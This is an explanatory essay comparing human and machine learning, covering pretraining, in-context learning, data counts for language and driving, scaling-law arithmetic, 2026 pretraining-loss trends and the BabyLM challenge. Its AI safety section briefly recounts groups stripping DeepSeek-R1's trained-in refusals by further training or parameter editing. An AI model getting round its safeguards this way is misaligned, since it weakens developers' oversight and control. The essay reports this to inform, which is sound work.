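# Human learning and machine learning: how they compare, and what the comparison implies for AI safety

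## How people and machines learn, and how to compare them

Learning, in people and machines, is improvement that comes from experience. A child learns to talk by hearing speech and joining in. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquires its abilities as its developers train it on an enormous amount of text. People have compared the two kinds of learning for about as long as the technology has existed. The cognitive scientists who promoted artificial neural networks in the 1980s offered them as models of the mind, and Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, still treats them as a provisional model of human learning, on the grounds that nobody has a well-developed theory of how people learn. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm, have a more practical interest in the comparison, because it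 bears on how to predict and control those systems.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. These start out random, so the untrained network produces gibberish. A simple fact, that Brazil is larger than France, can illustrate what happens during training.

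In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers split a vast collection of text into tokens, units somewhat shorter than a word on average. Given a stretch of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then computes a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that does come next. Suppose the text is "Brazil is larger than France" and the network, after the first four words, gives "France" a probability of 1 per cent. The loss is 4.6 in natural logarithms; at 50 per cent it would be 0.7. Gradient descent then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. If the network learns this fact, it holds it in the same billions of parameters as everything else it has learned, because training does not store the sentence as a separate record.

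A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow "Which is larger, France or Brazil?" with another quiz question instead of an answer. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case instructions paired with good responses, until an answer becomes the likely continuation. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from human preferences (a rater marks "Brazil" above a confident "France") or from an automatic check, as for mathematics problems and computer code. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing these later stages as a removable filter on a neutral core, since they change the same parameters that encode the model's knowledge.

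The developers then fix the parameters and release the model. Later conversations don't change them, but the model can still adapt to material in its current input, which is called in-context learning. For example, a user can paste in the areas of ten invented countries, ask which is largest and get the right answer, though none of the ten appeared in training. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an early case in which a model was given a list of house sizes and prices and continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the numbers, though not very well.

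A model loses what it learned from its context once that context is gone, unless the product around it saves notes and inserts them into a later input. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the researcher Andrej Karpathy told Patel that knowledge in the parameters is like a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, while material in the context is like working memory. Patel gave rough figures for the difference. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its parameters have room for about 0.07 bits per training token. Each token of context adds about 320 kilobytes to the model's temporary store, 35 million times as much.

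### How a person learns

Human learning has no such clear stages. A newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular senses and muscles, and some animals inherit much more. Karpathy gives the example of the zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. But as Patel pointed out to him, the genome is far too small to hold a value for every synapse, so it must pass on something closer to a plan for growth together with rules for learning.

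People then learn from experience for years before anyone gives them a formal lesson. Some of this learning resembles machine training. In classical conditioning, which Pavlov studied in dogs, an animal learns to predict one event from another. In operant conditioning, actions that bring rewards become more frequent. Rothschild compares classical conditioning to next-token prediction and operant conditioning to reinforcement learning. Rothschild also notes that dopamine signals in mammals' brains track the gap between expected and actual reward, much as one standard machine-learning method does.

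Instruction fits the parallel less well. A child may hear once from a teacher that Brazil is larger than France and remember it for life. The same child can ask why it matters, or work out that Brazil must also be larger than Belgium. For practical skills, teachers combine explanation with repetition. Despatch's *Driving skills* (2026), from the blog that Britain's driving-test agency writes for instructors, sets out 27 skills and a sequence in which learners study written rules, take lessons, practise privately between lessons, and reflect on questions about what they would do and what would happen as a result. All of this goes into one continuing memory, and people never reach a point where they stop learning and start using what they have learned.

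### Three ways of lining the two up

Much disagreement about whether people learn better than machines comes down to which part of a human history belongs opposite pretraining.

Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution". Both are slow, and both produce a learner that can then adapt quickly. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) compares changes to a network's weights to selection acting on genes over generations, and in-context learning to an organism's flexibility within its lifetime. Patel objected that evolution passes on a way to acquire knowledge, whereas pretraining fills a model with the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining does both, and that models might do better with less of the knowledge.

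An experiment in *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) suggests that the two can be separated. Its model was trained only on artificial sequences, each in a newly invented "language", but it then learned to predict natural-language text placed in its context. Its prediction loss fell from eight bits per byte, equivalent to blind guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes, depending on the language. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training for another reason. Nearly everything animals learn is lost when they die, whereas AI training keeps accumulating what it has learned in the model's parameters. He was arguing against a forecast that AI abilities would leap suddenly, as human abilities did once culture took off.

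The alternative is to compare pretraining with a human lifetime, and the random network with a newborn. People then appear to need far less data, since models pretrain on trillions of tokens and nobody hears trillions of words. But a newborn's brain already has structure inherited through evolution. Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, tried to give a model a similar inheritance. They used an outer loop, standing in for evolution, to produce a pattern of connections, then trained a model with that pattern on 100 million tokens, roughly the scale of a childhood. It did as well as or better than two closely matched models without the inherited pattern, though the result is preliminary. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) cautions that even where a model's progress during training resembles a child's, the resemblance is only a correlation, and that better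 evidence comes from altering the training and checking whether development changes as theory predicts.

One can also leave out pretraining and compare a trained model's in-context learning with what an educated adult picks up from a new lesson. Each then brings a great deal of earlier learning to a small amount of new material. Models do much better in this comparison, but they do not retain the lesson. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats even this as a difference of degree. It describes pretraining as in-context learning over a very large context, and current models as lacking a way to transfer what they learn from the fast-changing level to the slow one. Amodei places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and lifetime learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. This view seems the most defensible, and it means that no single ratio can express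 how much better people learn.

### The case of learning to drive

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in 2025 that a teenager is ready to drive after about ten hours. British figures are higher. The Department for Transport's *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers* (2026) cites studies in which new drivers reported, on average, 37 to 52 hours with an instructor and 13 to 20 more with family and friends. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports tens of billions of simulated miles in addition to those driven on the road.

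If we count only road miles and assume an average of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's system has driven for 8 million hours and a learner for about 70, a ratio of more than 100,000 to one. But before the first lesson, the learner has already spent seventeen years seeing, moving about and riding in cars. At fourteen waking hours a day, that is about 87,000 hours, and including them reduces the ratio to roughly 90 to one. Nobody can state a ratio if the human side also includes evolution's hundreds of millions of years of selection for sight and movement.

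Sutskever accepts that last point for vision and movement but resists it for mathematics and programming, which people learn from little data even though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning as well as a better start.

The ratios need a further correction, since sample efficiency means how little experience a learner needs to reach *a given level* of skill. Waymo's total includes miles of ordinary taxi service, so it is far higher than basic competence required. A driving licence, meanwhile, requires only modest skill. People aged 17 to 24 hold 6 per cent of British licences but were involved in 24 per cent of fatal and serious collisions in 2024, according to the Department for Transport.

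If we compare in-context learning to a later lesson, the question becomes how someone who can already drive copes with an unfamiliar car or city. Most people manage a hire car abroad after a few awkward minutes. Results for machines are mixed. In simulation, *MVAdapt* (2026) gave a driving model a description of each vehicle's physics. Without further training, the model averaged above 60 points on vehicles it had not encountered, compared with more than 80 for a specialised model in its own vehicle. For an unusually large truck, it needed a few examples first.

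Self-driving systems have more trouble in new cities. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reviews work in which collisions rose substantially when systems were moved to a new city, and in which large models worked in cities resembling their training data but needed new demonstrations for very different traffic. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes sharp declines in performance when signs, rules and driving habits change, with costly retraining as a common remedy. People still do better here because they carry their driving skill over to the new city, and this has little to do with hours of practice.

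### Generalisation, priors and shortcuts

Generalisation is applying what one has learned to cases outside the training experience, but cognitive scientists and AI researchers use the word differently. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three senses. The word can mean the process of forming a concept from examples, extending it to new situations, or adapting it by analogy. It can mean the product of that process, such as a category or a rule. It can also mean the operation of applying a finished model to new data, which is the central sense in statistical machine learning.

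The main mathematical theories of generalization assume that new data resemble the training data. There is no general guarantee that a system will perform well on out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike what it was trained on. Ilievski and colleagues conclude that people form sparse abstractions that they can recombine, while statistical systems form probability distributions that fail when a task differs too much from the training data.

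They explain the human advantage largely by priors. A prior is what a learner assumes before seeing the data, whether built in or learned earlier. A child who hears a spaniel on a carpet called a "dog" assumes the word covers other dogs too, not just spaniels on carpets. Waymo also uses the term for its detailed street maps, which let the car's computer focus on anything new, such as a temporary stop sign.

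Stephen Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on education who holds that people and neural networks learn in more or less the same way, found the paper unconvincing. He objected that much of its case rests on older machine learning, including a "no-free-lunch" theorem from 1997, and that when it discusses recent systems, its complaint shifts from what they cannot do to the fact that nobody knows how they do it. He is largely right about the theorem, under which every learning method without prior knowledge generalises equally well when averaged over all possible distributions. This applies to brains as much as to networks, so the theorem shows that a learner needs a prior but not which learners have a good one. Downes also dismisses the appeal to common-sense priors as a scholarly way of saying "we just know". He goes too far here, because researchers can give a model a prior and measure the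 effect, as Kotar and Tuckute did.

A poor prior or poor data can lead a learner to a shortcut, a pattern that works on the training data but is not the rule the designers meant to teach. In an example from Ilievski and colleagues, an image classifier might separate oranges from avocados by colour alone and make no mistakes until it is given a picture of a green orange.

A model can also use a shortcut to compare Brazil with France. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), researchers trained small language models from scratch and tested at intervals what best predicted their answers to questions about which country is larger: the real difference in area, how often each country's name occurs in the training text, or the order of the names in the question. The models passed through three phases, each with a different strategy. A model that relies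 on frequency or position answers "France". When the more familiar name belongs to the larger country, the same model answers correctly, and its answer looks the same as one based on knowledge of the areas.

A test score may not show how the learner reached it, sometimes because of a problem with the test itself. Ilievski and colleagues cite a finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on tests published before its release and much worse on later ones, because test material had leaked into its training data. People also cram and take shortcuts. British driving instructors complained that the driving agency's website focused too much on passing the test, and the agency rewrote it to focus on driving safely. Still, examiners can assume more about people than about machines. Anyone who passes a driving test can almost certainly recognise a pedestrian in fancy dress, but we would need separate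 evidence that a machine with the same score can do so.

### What AI safety takes from the comparison

People also usually take human background for granted when they predict what an AI system will do. If they are unsure how a system will act in a new situation, they ask, often without noticing, what a person with the same record would do. Lin describes two folk theories that develop around this habit. One treats the model as a mind with stable beliefs and goals, and the other, in reaction, dismisses it as autocomplete. Both misjudge what particular systems can do. Still, there is some basis for expecting models to act like people, since they learn from human writing. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology*, in a passage quoted by Glenn Lockwood, that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from pretraining.

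The other use is control, where developers borrow from teaching, reward and supervision. Fine-tuning on good responses resembles teaching by example, and reinforcement learning resembles reward. Driving again offers a parallel for supervision. A British learner drives beside a qualified driver, takes a test, and then spends two years on probation, losing the licence if they reach six penalty points. Waymo uses a separate AI "critic" to find faults in its cars' driving, and an independent onboard layer blocks any planned path that would break a limit or risk a collision.

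Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. It is partly a problem of generalisation, because teaching and reward succeed only if the lesson extends to cases that nobody taught. Outside supervision requires less of the learner, but it protects only where someone keeps it in place. Lin recounts that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, had both kinds of control on political subjects. Training had built refusals into its parameters, and filters in the official app cut off further answers. Independent groups took the parameters without the app and reduced the refusals by further training or by editing the parameters directly. The model largely kept its ability to reason.

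## Counting the experience each learner needs

The simplest way to compare people with language models is to count the words each has encountered. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At fourteen waking hours a day, that comes to about 184 million words over eighteen years, close to his figure of 200 million tokens from birth to adulthood. He estimates that frontier models, the most capable of their day, are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

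The ratio therefore ranges from 50,000 (10 trillion divided by 200 million) to a million (200 trillion divided by 200 million). Patel's summary, "close to a million fold", corresponds to the top of that range. For Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the ratio is 75,000.

His hourly figure is a rough guess, and probably too high for small children. It implies about ten million words a year. Gilkerson and colleagues recorded American families at home and estimated in 2017 that children under four hear a few million words a year from adults. But an error of a factor of two or three hardly matters when the ratio is in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

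A more serious problem is that the learners reach different levels of skill. Sample efficiency compares how much experience learners need to reach the same level, and a count of total words does not hold that level fixed. A frontier model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on tax law and organic chemistry. No eighteen-year-old can do all that, and some of the model's trillions of tokens went toward that breadth. A fair count would stop at the token where the model first matched the eighteen-year-old, but no single token marks that point, because models overtake people on different skills at different times. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, points out that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, though it is far worse than they are at most things people use language for. Other researchers fix the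 amount of experience instead, training models on about as many words as a child receives and measuring the skill they reach.

### Driving hours

Patel says a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which is well below what British learners report. He adds that even if we count the teenager's sixteen years of experience before the first lesson, self-driving systems have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

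Sixteen years at fourteen waking hours a day is about 82,000 hours. For his claim to hold, machines would therefore need 82 million to 820 million hours of driving, or 2 to 20 billion miles at 25 miles an hour. Waymo's 200 million road miles are a tenth of the lower figure. Its tens of billions of simulated miles reach the range, as do the roughly 10 billion miles Tesla's customers have driven with its supervised system, if all of those count as training data. Most of the remaining gap therefore depends on whether simulated miles count as experience. If they do, the time a human learner spends mentally rehearsing a difficult junction should perhaps count too.

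### What the senses add

The word count also leaves out everything a child sees, hears and touches. Patel accepts that sensory input could raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If that total is 10 billion to 200 billion, the ratio falls to between 50 and 20,000.

Any such figure requires converting seconds of sight into tokens, and there is no agreed rate. Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea-pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over an eighteen-year-old's 92,000 waking hours, that is about 400 terabytes. A corpus of 100 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, is 200 terabytes. By raw volume, the eighteen-year-old has taken in more than many frontier models.

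But most of what the eye sends repeats what it sent a moment earlier. Gwern calls the raw bitrate meaningless for this reason, and notes that a picture can usually be represented in a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. At one picture a second and 300 tokens a picture, eighteen years of sight come to 100 billion tokens, which is within Patel's range. The raw count is about 2,000 times as large.

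People born blind or deaf provide a test that does not depend on the exchange rate. Patel and Gwern both observe that people born blind are not severely disadvantaged in every kind of thinking, even though sight makes up nearly all of the raw volume of sensory input. In Gwern's account, deaf and blind people do worse on language tasks, but their fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, is often normal. This is good evidence that the quantity of sensation does not explain the gap.

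The example of blind children is weaker evidence against a narrower claim, that a modest amount of physical experience may be enough, through whichever sense it comes. A blind child still handles objects, moves through rooms and finds out what happens when a cup tips over, while a model trained only on text has none of that experience. Results from machines give this claim little support so far. Gwern reports that adding images to text has not much changed how quickly models improve with data, and that training on robotics data had not helped with other tasks.

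Patel extends the argument to deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading. He says they take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens and are just as intelligent as hearing people. This part of the argument is weaker, because signing is also language and he doesn't count how much of it a deaf person sees.

### What the genome can hold

If pretraining corresponds to evolution, as Karpathy suggested, then a newborn resembles a model that has finished pretraining, and it is unfair to count human experience only from birth. Patel repeats his objection to Karpathy that the genome is too small.

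The arithmetic supports Patel. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome holds 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Patel says 3 gigabytes, which allows a whole byte for each pair, so the correction helps his case. He estimates that current frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, these take up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times the size of the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and storing even one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes. Much of the genome also has nothing to do with the brain.

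Patel thinks evolution found good hyperparameters, such as how fast connections change, and good loss functions, which define what counts as an error. On this view, the equivalent of training still takes place within a lifetime.

The size of the genome limits how much information evolution can pass on, but not how much experience that information can save. A short instruction can save a great deal of data. In a convolutional network, a long-established design for recognising images, a line or two of code applies the same pattern detectors to every part of the picture, so the network doesn't have to learn what an edge looks like in each corner separately. The wiring pattern that Kotar and Tuckute gave their model was an inheritance of this type. So the genome argument rules out inheriting knowledge in bulk, but inheritance could still reduce the experience a learner needs by an unknown amount.

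### What a larger model would save

A brain is also bigger than any language model, if one synapse counts as one parameter, and bigger models learn more from each token. There is a standard formula for how much more. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text, and fitted an equation to the losses they ended with. This scaling law takes its name from Chinchilla, the model they went on to build:

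L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues found a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024 and got a = 0.35 and b = 0.37.

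Because the two penalties simply add, a bigger model can remove the first but does nothing about the second. To find out how much data this could save, start with a model that gives the lowest loss for its training cost. The cost is roughly proportional to N times D. At the best balance, a 1 per cent increase in N must lower the loss by as much as a 1 per cent increase in D, or it would pay to shift spending from one to the other. This condition is

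a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

so the size penalty is b/a times the data penalty, and the two together equal (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now let the model grow without limit. The size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can rise to fill the space it leaves before the loss gets any worse. The smaller amount of data that now suffices, D′, satisfies

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

which gives a saving of

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

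The saving is 8.5-fold with Hoffmann's exponents and 7.1-fold with Besiroglu's. Patel rounds it to ten and concludes that size cannot explain a gap of thousands or millions.

His calculation assumes a model trained at that best balance, but companies usually train smaller models, which cost less to run, on far more text than the formula recommends for their size. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that they use up to 100 times the recommended amount. Training a model on k times the recommended data divides its data penalty by k^b. The size penalty then makes up a larger share of the total, so the possible saving grows to (1 + (b/a) × k^b)^(1/b).

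| Data the original model had | New model | Saving with Hoffmann's exponents | Saving with Besiroglu's exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recommended | 20 times larger | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| As recommended | Infinitely large | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| 10 times as much | Infinitely large | 29 | 29 |
| 100 times as much | Infinitely large | 140 | 180 |

The first row corresponds to the step from Patel's 5 trillion parameters to the brain's 100 trillion synapses. The third is close to Llama 3. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 1.4 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter version. That model was trained on about ten times as many. An infinitely large model could in theory have reached the same loss with about 500 billion tokens, which is still about 2,600 times what a person encounters by adulthood. For a model at the top of Patel's range, trained on 200 trillion tokens and exceeding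 the rule of thumb a hundredfold, the remaining ratio to a person's experience is 5,600 to 7,000. So Patel's figure of ten is too low for the models companies build, but his conclusion still holds.

The result depends on exponents of around 0.3, so Patel's further claim that different constants would not change its nature is too strong. If both exponents were 0.1, the saving would be 2^10, or 1,024, and at 0.05 it would be about a million. Researchers measured the exponents with one training method on one architecture, the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The largest of Hoffmann's 400 models had about 16 billion parameters, so extending the result to infinitely many parameters is also a very long extrapolation.

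The derivation shows that adding parameters alone would not reduce the number of words this type of model needs to the number a person gets. It doesn't cover other kinds of learner, which could have quite different constants. Gwern speculates that the brain is one of these, an enormously oversized network that learns from a small, varied set of data by making very large adjustments, and so performs badly until late in its training. He rates his own proposal "unlikely". Patel infers that people are on a different scaling curve. He may well be right, but nobody has measured a person's L on a model's training text or shown how it changes with the number of words heard.

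Network size may explain more of the gap in driving. The network that steers has to fit in the car's memory. Recent Teslas have 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, which is some 3,000 times fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. If driving follows a law of the same form, many of those billions of miles compensate for the network's small size.

### How much of the gap is real

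Some AI researchers accept these facts but think most of the gap comes from bad comparisons of people who have years of knowledge with networks that start from random numbers, or of large brains with small deployed models. They also argue that companies have had little reason to save data while text was plentiful. For example, four passes over the same text lower the loss almost as much as one pass over four times as much new text, but new text has usually been the better use of the same computation. On this view, known methods such as learned world models could close much of the remaining gap, though most of them would need more computation for each example.

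Patel has a good answer to part of this. If pretraining does only what evolution and childhood do for a person, a pretrained model should pick up its next skill about as quickly as an educated adult does. Patel says that it needs far more help. AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill, including specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files, to write examples, reasoning and marking schemes. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

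His evidence is the job advertisements and the billions of dollars a year that the data industry earns, neither of which is a controlled comparison. A company that sells a model to millions of users may also want it to be much more reliable than a competent beginner, and pay for many more examples to achieve that. Counterexamples are also easy to find. For instance, a current model can often use an unfamiliar programming library correctly after reading its documentation once.

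However, the counterexamples all come from in-context learning, and Patel is talking about lasting skills. Models learn those more slowly than people do, and none of the objections about senses, genes or size removes that difference. The sceptics are right that the headline ratios exaggerate it. A millionfold gap is hard to defend, and a gap of some thousandfold for language is easier to defend, although it too leaves out the unknown value of what people inherit and sense.

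This slowness need not hold back automation much. Patel himself points out that a company can train a model once, however wastefully, and spread the cost over billions of sessions. The slowness matters more for forecasts of what AI systems will do once they take over AI research. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought expects that the first systems to match human researchers overall will still learn less from a given amount of data than people do. These systems will know today's methods from millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs, but no such material will exist for the methods they have just invented. Forethought thinks this would slow progress without stopping it, because the systems could also look for a better learning algorithm.

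This matters for safety because a model that needs many examples is likely to be least dependable in situations that have few, and dangerous situations are often new. The amount of computation needed to save data also matters. If developers can save data only by using more computation, governments that track or limit large computing clusters will keep some influence over AI development. A learner that needed less data and less computation would weaken that influence.

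### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

If developers had already found a way to get more out of each token, their pretraining losses should fall faster, and OpenAI's have. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the company's internal measurements of the −log *p* that training lowers, averaged over a text kept out of the training data. It proposes this metric as a basis for shared safety standards.

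According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the results. Across 13 models tested on a fixed sample from OpenAI's own codebase, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

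Loss can fall faster without the model making better use of data. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss L falls when the model gets bigger, when it reads more text, or when the constants change. Only a change in the constants could mean that the model learns more from the same text. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date and gives no figures for parameters, tokens or computing power. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says he would like to see the same plot against training computation. He also expects some gains to come from routine decisions, such as how much code to include in the training data. More code would lower the loss on a test made of code even if the learning method stayed the same.

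The timing has a fairly ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up with the computing power it already had. This fits the data in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then dropped steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards.

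Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurements. The test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it released GPT-4o, and the figures may not be adjusted for this. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in the flat years, but it would not explain a fall that began in 2026.

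Patel and Han separated the causes more directly, though on much smaller models. They trained models using different combinations of published model-building recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so most of the improvement came from better text. Patel and Han warn that text quality may matter less for large models, and that many design advances were valuable because they made larger training runs possible. Their result is still a reason not to attribute the 2026 acceleration to a better learner before OpenAI releases the missing figures. On present evidence, larger training runs and a backlog of ordinary improvements are the likelier cause.

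Pretraining loss also leaves out a growing part of a model's experience. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in December, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from o3's additional reinforcement learning, which a count of pretraining tokens would miss. METR has since suggested a related reason why loss broke its trend in 2026 while two broader indices of capability did not. Its hypothesis, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use a long output, which a test of single-token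 predictions cannot detect.

These gaps matter for control because Pachocki wants companies to agree on levels of loss that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica reports that Anthropic sees two problems with a limit on pretraining. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment difficulties, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train.

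## Training machines on a child's share of experience

Much of the research that limits a model to a child's share of language centres on BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023 and draws linguists, psychologists and computer scientists.

Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge train a language model from scratch on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the official 100-million-word collection has 29 million words of transcribed conversation with children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles and 15 million of Wikipedia in simple English, with adult dialogue making up the rest. Entrants may use other text instead if they keep to the word limit.

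For two years, teams could also train on the text as many times as they liked, and in 2024 more passes produced better models. Since 2025 the organisers have capped exposure at ten times the corpus, so a model in the larger division trains on at most a billion words, counting repeats. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the cap: nothing in childhood corresponds to hundreds of passes through the same text, and unlimited passes favour teams with more computing power.

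### Testing grammar with pairs of sentences

A model this small can't reliably follow an instruction to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, so testers compare the probabilities it assigns to sentences in minimal pairs. The two sentences in a minimal pair differ in one grammatical feature, as in "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". Software adds up the log probabilities of each sentence's tokens, and the model earns a point if the grammatical sentence is more probable. BLiMP, the most widely used test of this kind, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

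*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares results from several years. Individual people score nearly 90 per cent on the pairs, and their pooled judgements score 96. The best BabyLM entry, a 2024 model called GPT-BERT, scored 86 per cent after training on 100 million words. Training the 2023 winner on 100 million words instead of 10 million raised its score only from 80 to 85 per cent.

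Researchers disagree about what these scores measure. Bazin and colleagues cite one group who point out that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to a slightly different one, so models face an easier task. Another group replies that the probability of a sentence depends mostly on its meaning, so pairing sentences with nearly the same meaning isolates the grammar. The second argument is a good reason to use pairs, but it doesn't show that a model with a high score could write grammatical sentences of its own.

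Some of the 2025 entries did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. Models can evidently learn much of everyday English grammar from a child-sized amount of text. Other abilities need more text. Charpentier and colleagues report that the small models were still well behind on language understanding and did little better than chance on a test of basic knowledge about the world.

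BabyLM models also failed to develop reliable in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for it formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while BabyLM models stop at a billion words, or about 1.3 billion tokens. Models seem to acquire this quick way of learning only after reading far more than any child hears, at least when they train on ordinary text. Training on artificial sequences, as in *Learning to Learn a Language*, may be another way to develop it.

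### What won in 2025 and what came next

The organisers gave separate prizes for skill at language tasks and for human-likeness. The human-likeness score measures, for example, whether words to which the model assigns a low probability also slow down human readers, whether the model learns words in the same order as children, and whether it inflects invented words as people do. The organisers trained the baselines in the table themselves, and most are versions of the 2024 winner.

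| Division | Winner on language tasks | Language score | Best baseline | Human-likeness | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 | 8.4 | 19.8 |
| 100 million words | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 | 12.6 | 26.5 |
| With a teacher model | BLM | 54.4 | 54.1 | 20.8 | 20.4 |

The first two winners learn by filling in hidden words. AMLM-Hard-Decay focuses its training on the words that are hard for it to predict, while Simple Diffusion varies how much of the text is hidden. BLM writes endings to stories, and a larger Llama model grades them for coherence, readability and creativity. The grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

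The gains were small, and there were none in the 100-million-word division, where the 2024 design, retrained with ten passes over the data, beat every new entry. Feedback from a teacher model didn't help much either, even though the teacher had been trained on far more text than the model it taught. Choshen and colleagues note that no entry with a teacher outperformed the models that learned from text alone, and in 2026 they merged the division for teacher feedback into the main ones.

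In the 10-million-word division, the winner on language tasks was among the least human-like models, and a different entry, MoEP, won the human-likeness prize with a score of 31.5. In the other divisions the two scores tended to rise together, so skill and human-likeness are compatible, but a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate Chinese contest that also had different winners for language understanding and for matching human data.

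The fourth BabyLM challenge, in 2026, added Dutch and Chinese. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English BLiMP score on the challenge's leaderboard on 6 May was 80.75 per cent. This is lower than GPT-BERT's 86 per cent, probably partly because of the limit on passes through the training data.

Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, found a more basic obstacle. The Chinchilla formula, in which a larger model never does worse, fails when a model reads the same few million words ten times. They trained standard models with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Larger models fitted the training text better, but scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, soon levelled off as model size increased, and began to fall when the training text was smallest. The large models were memorising the text, which didn't improve their grammar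 but did help on a test of the properties of things, where stored facts are useful.

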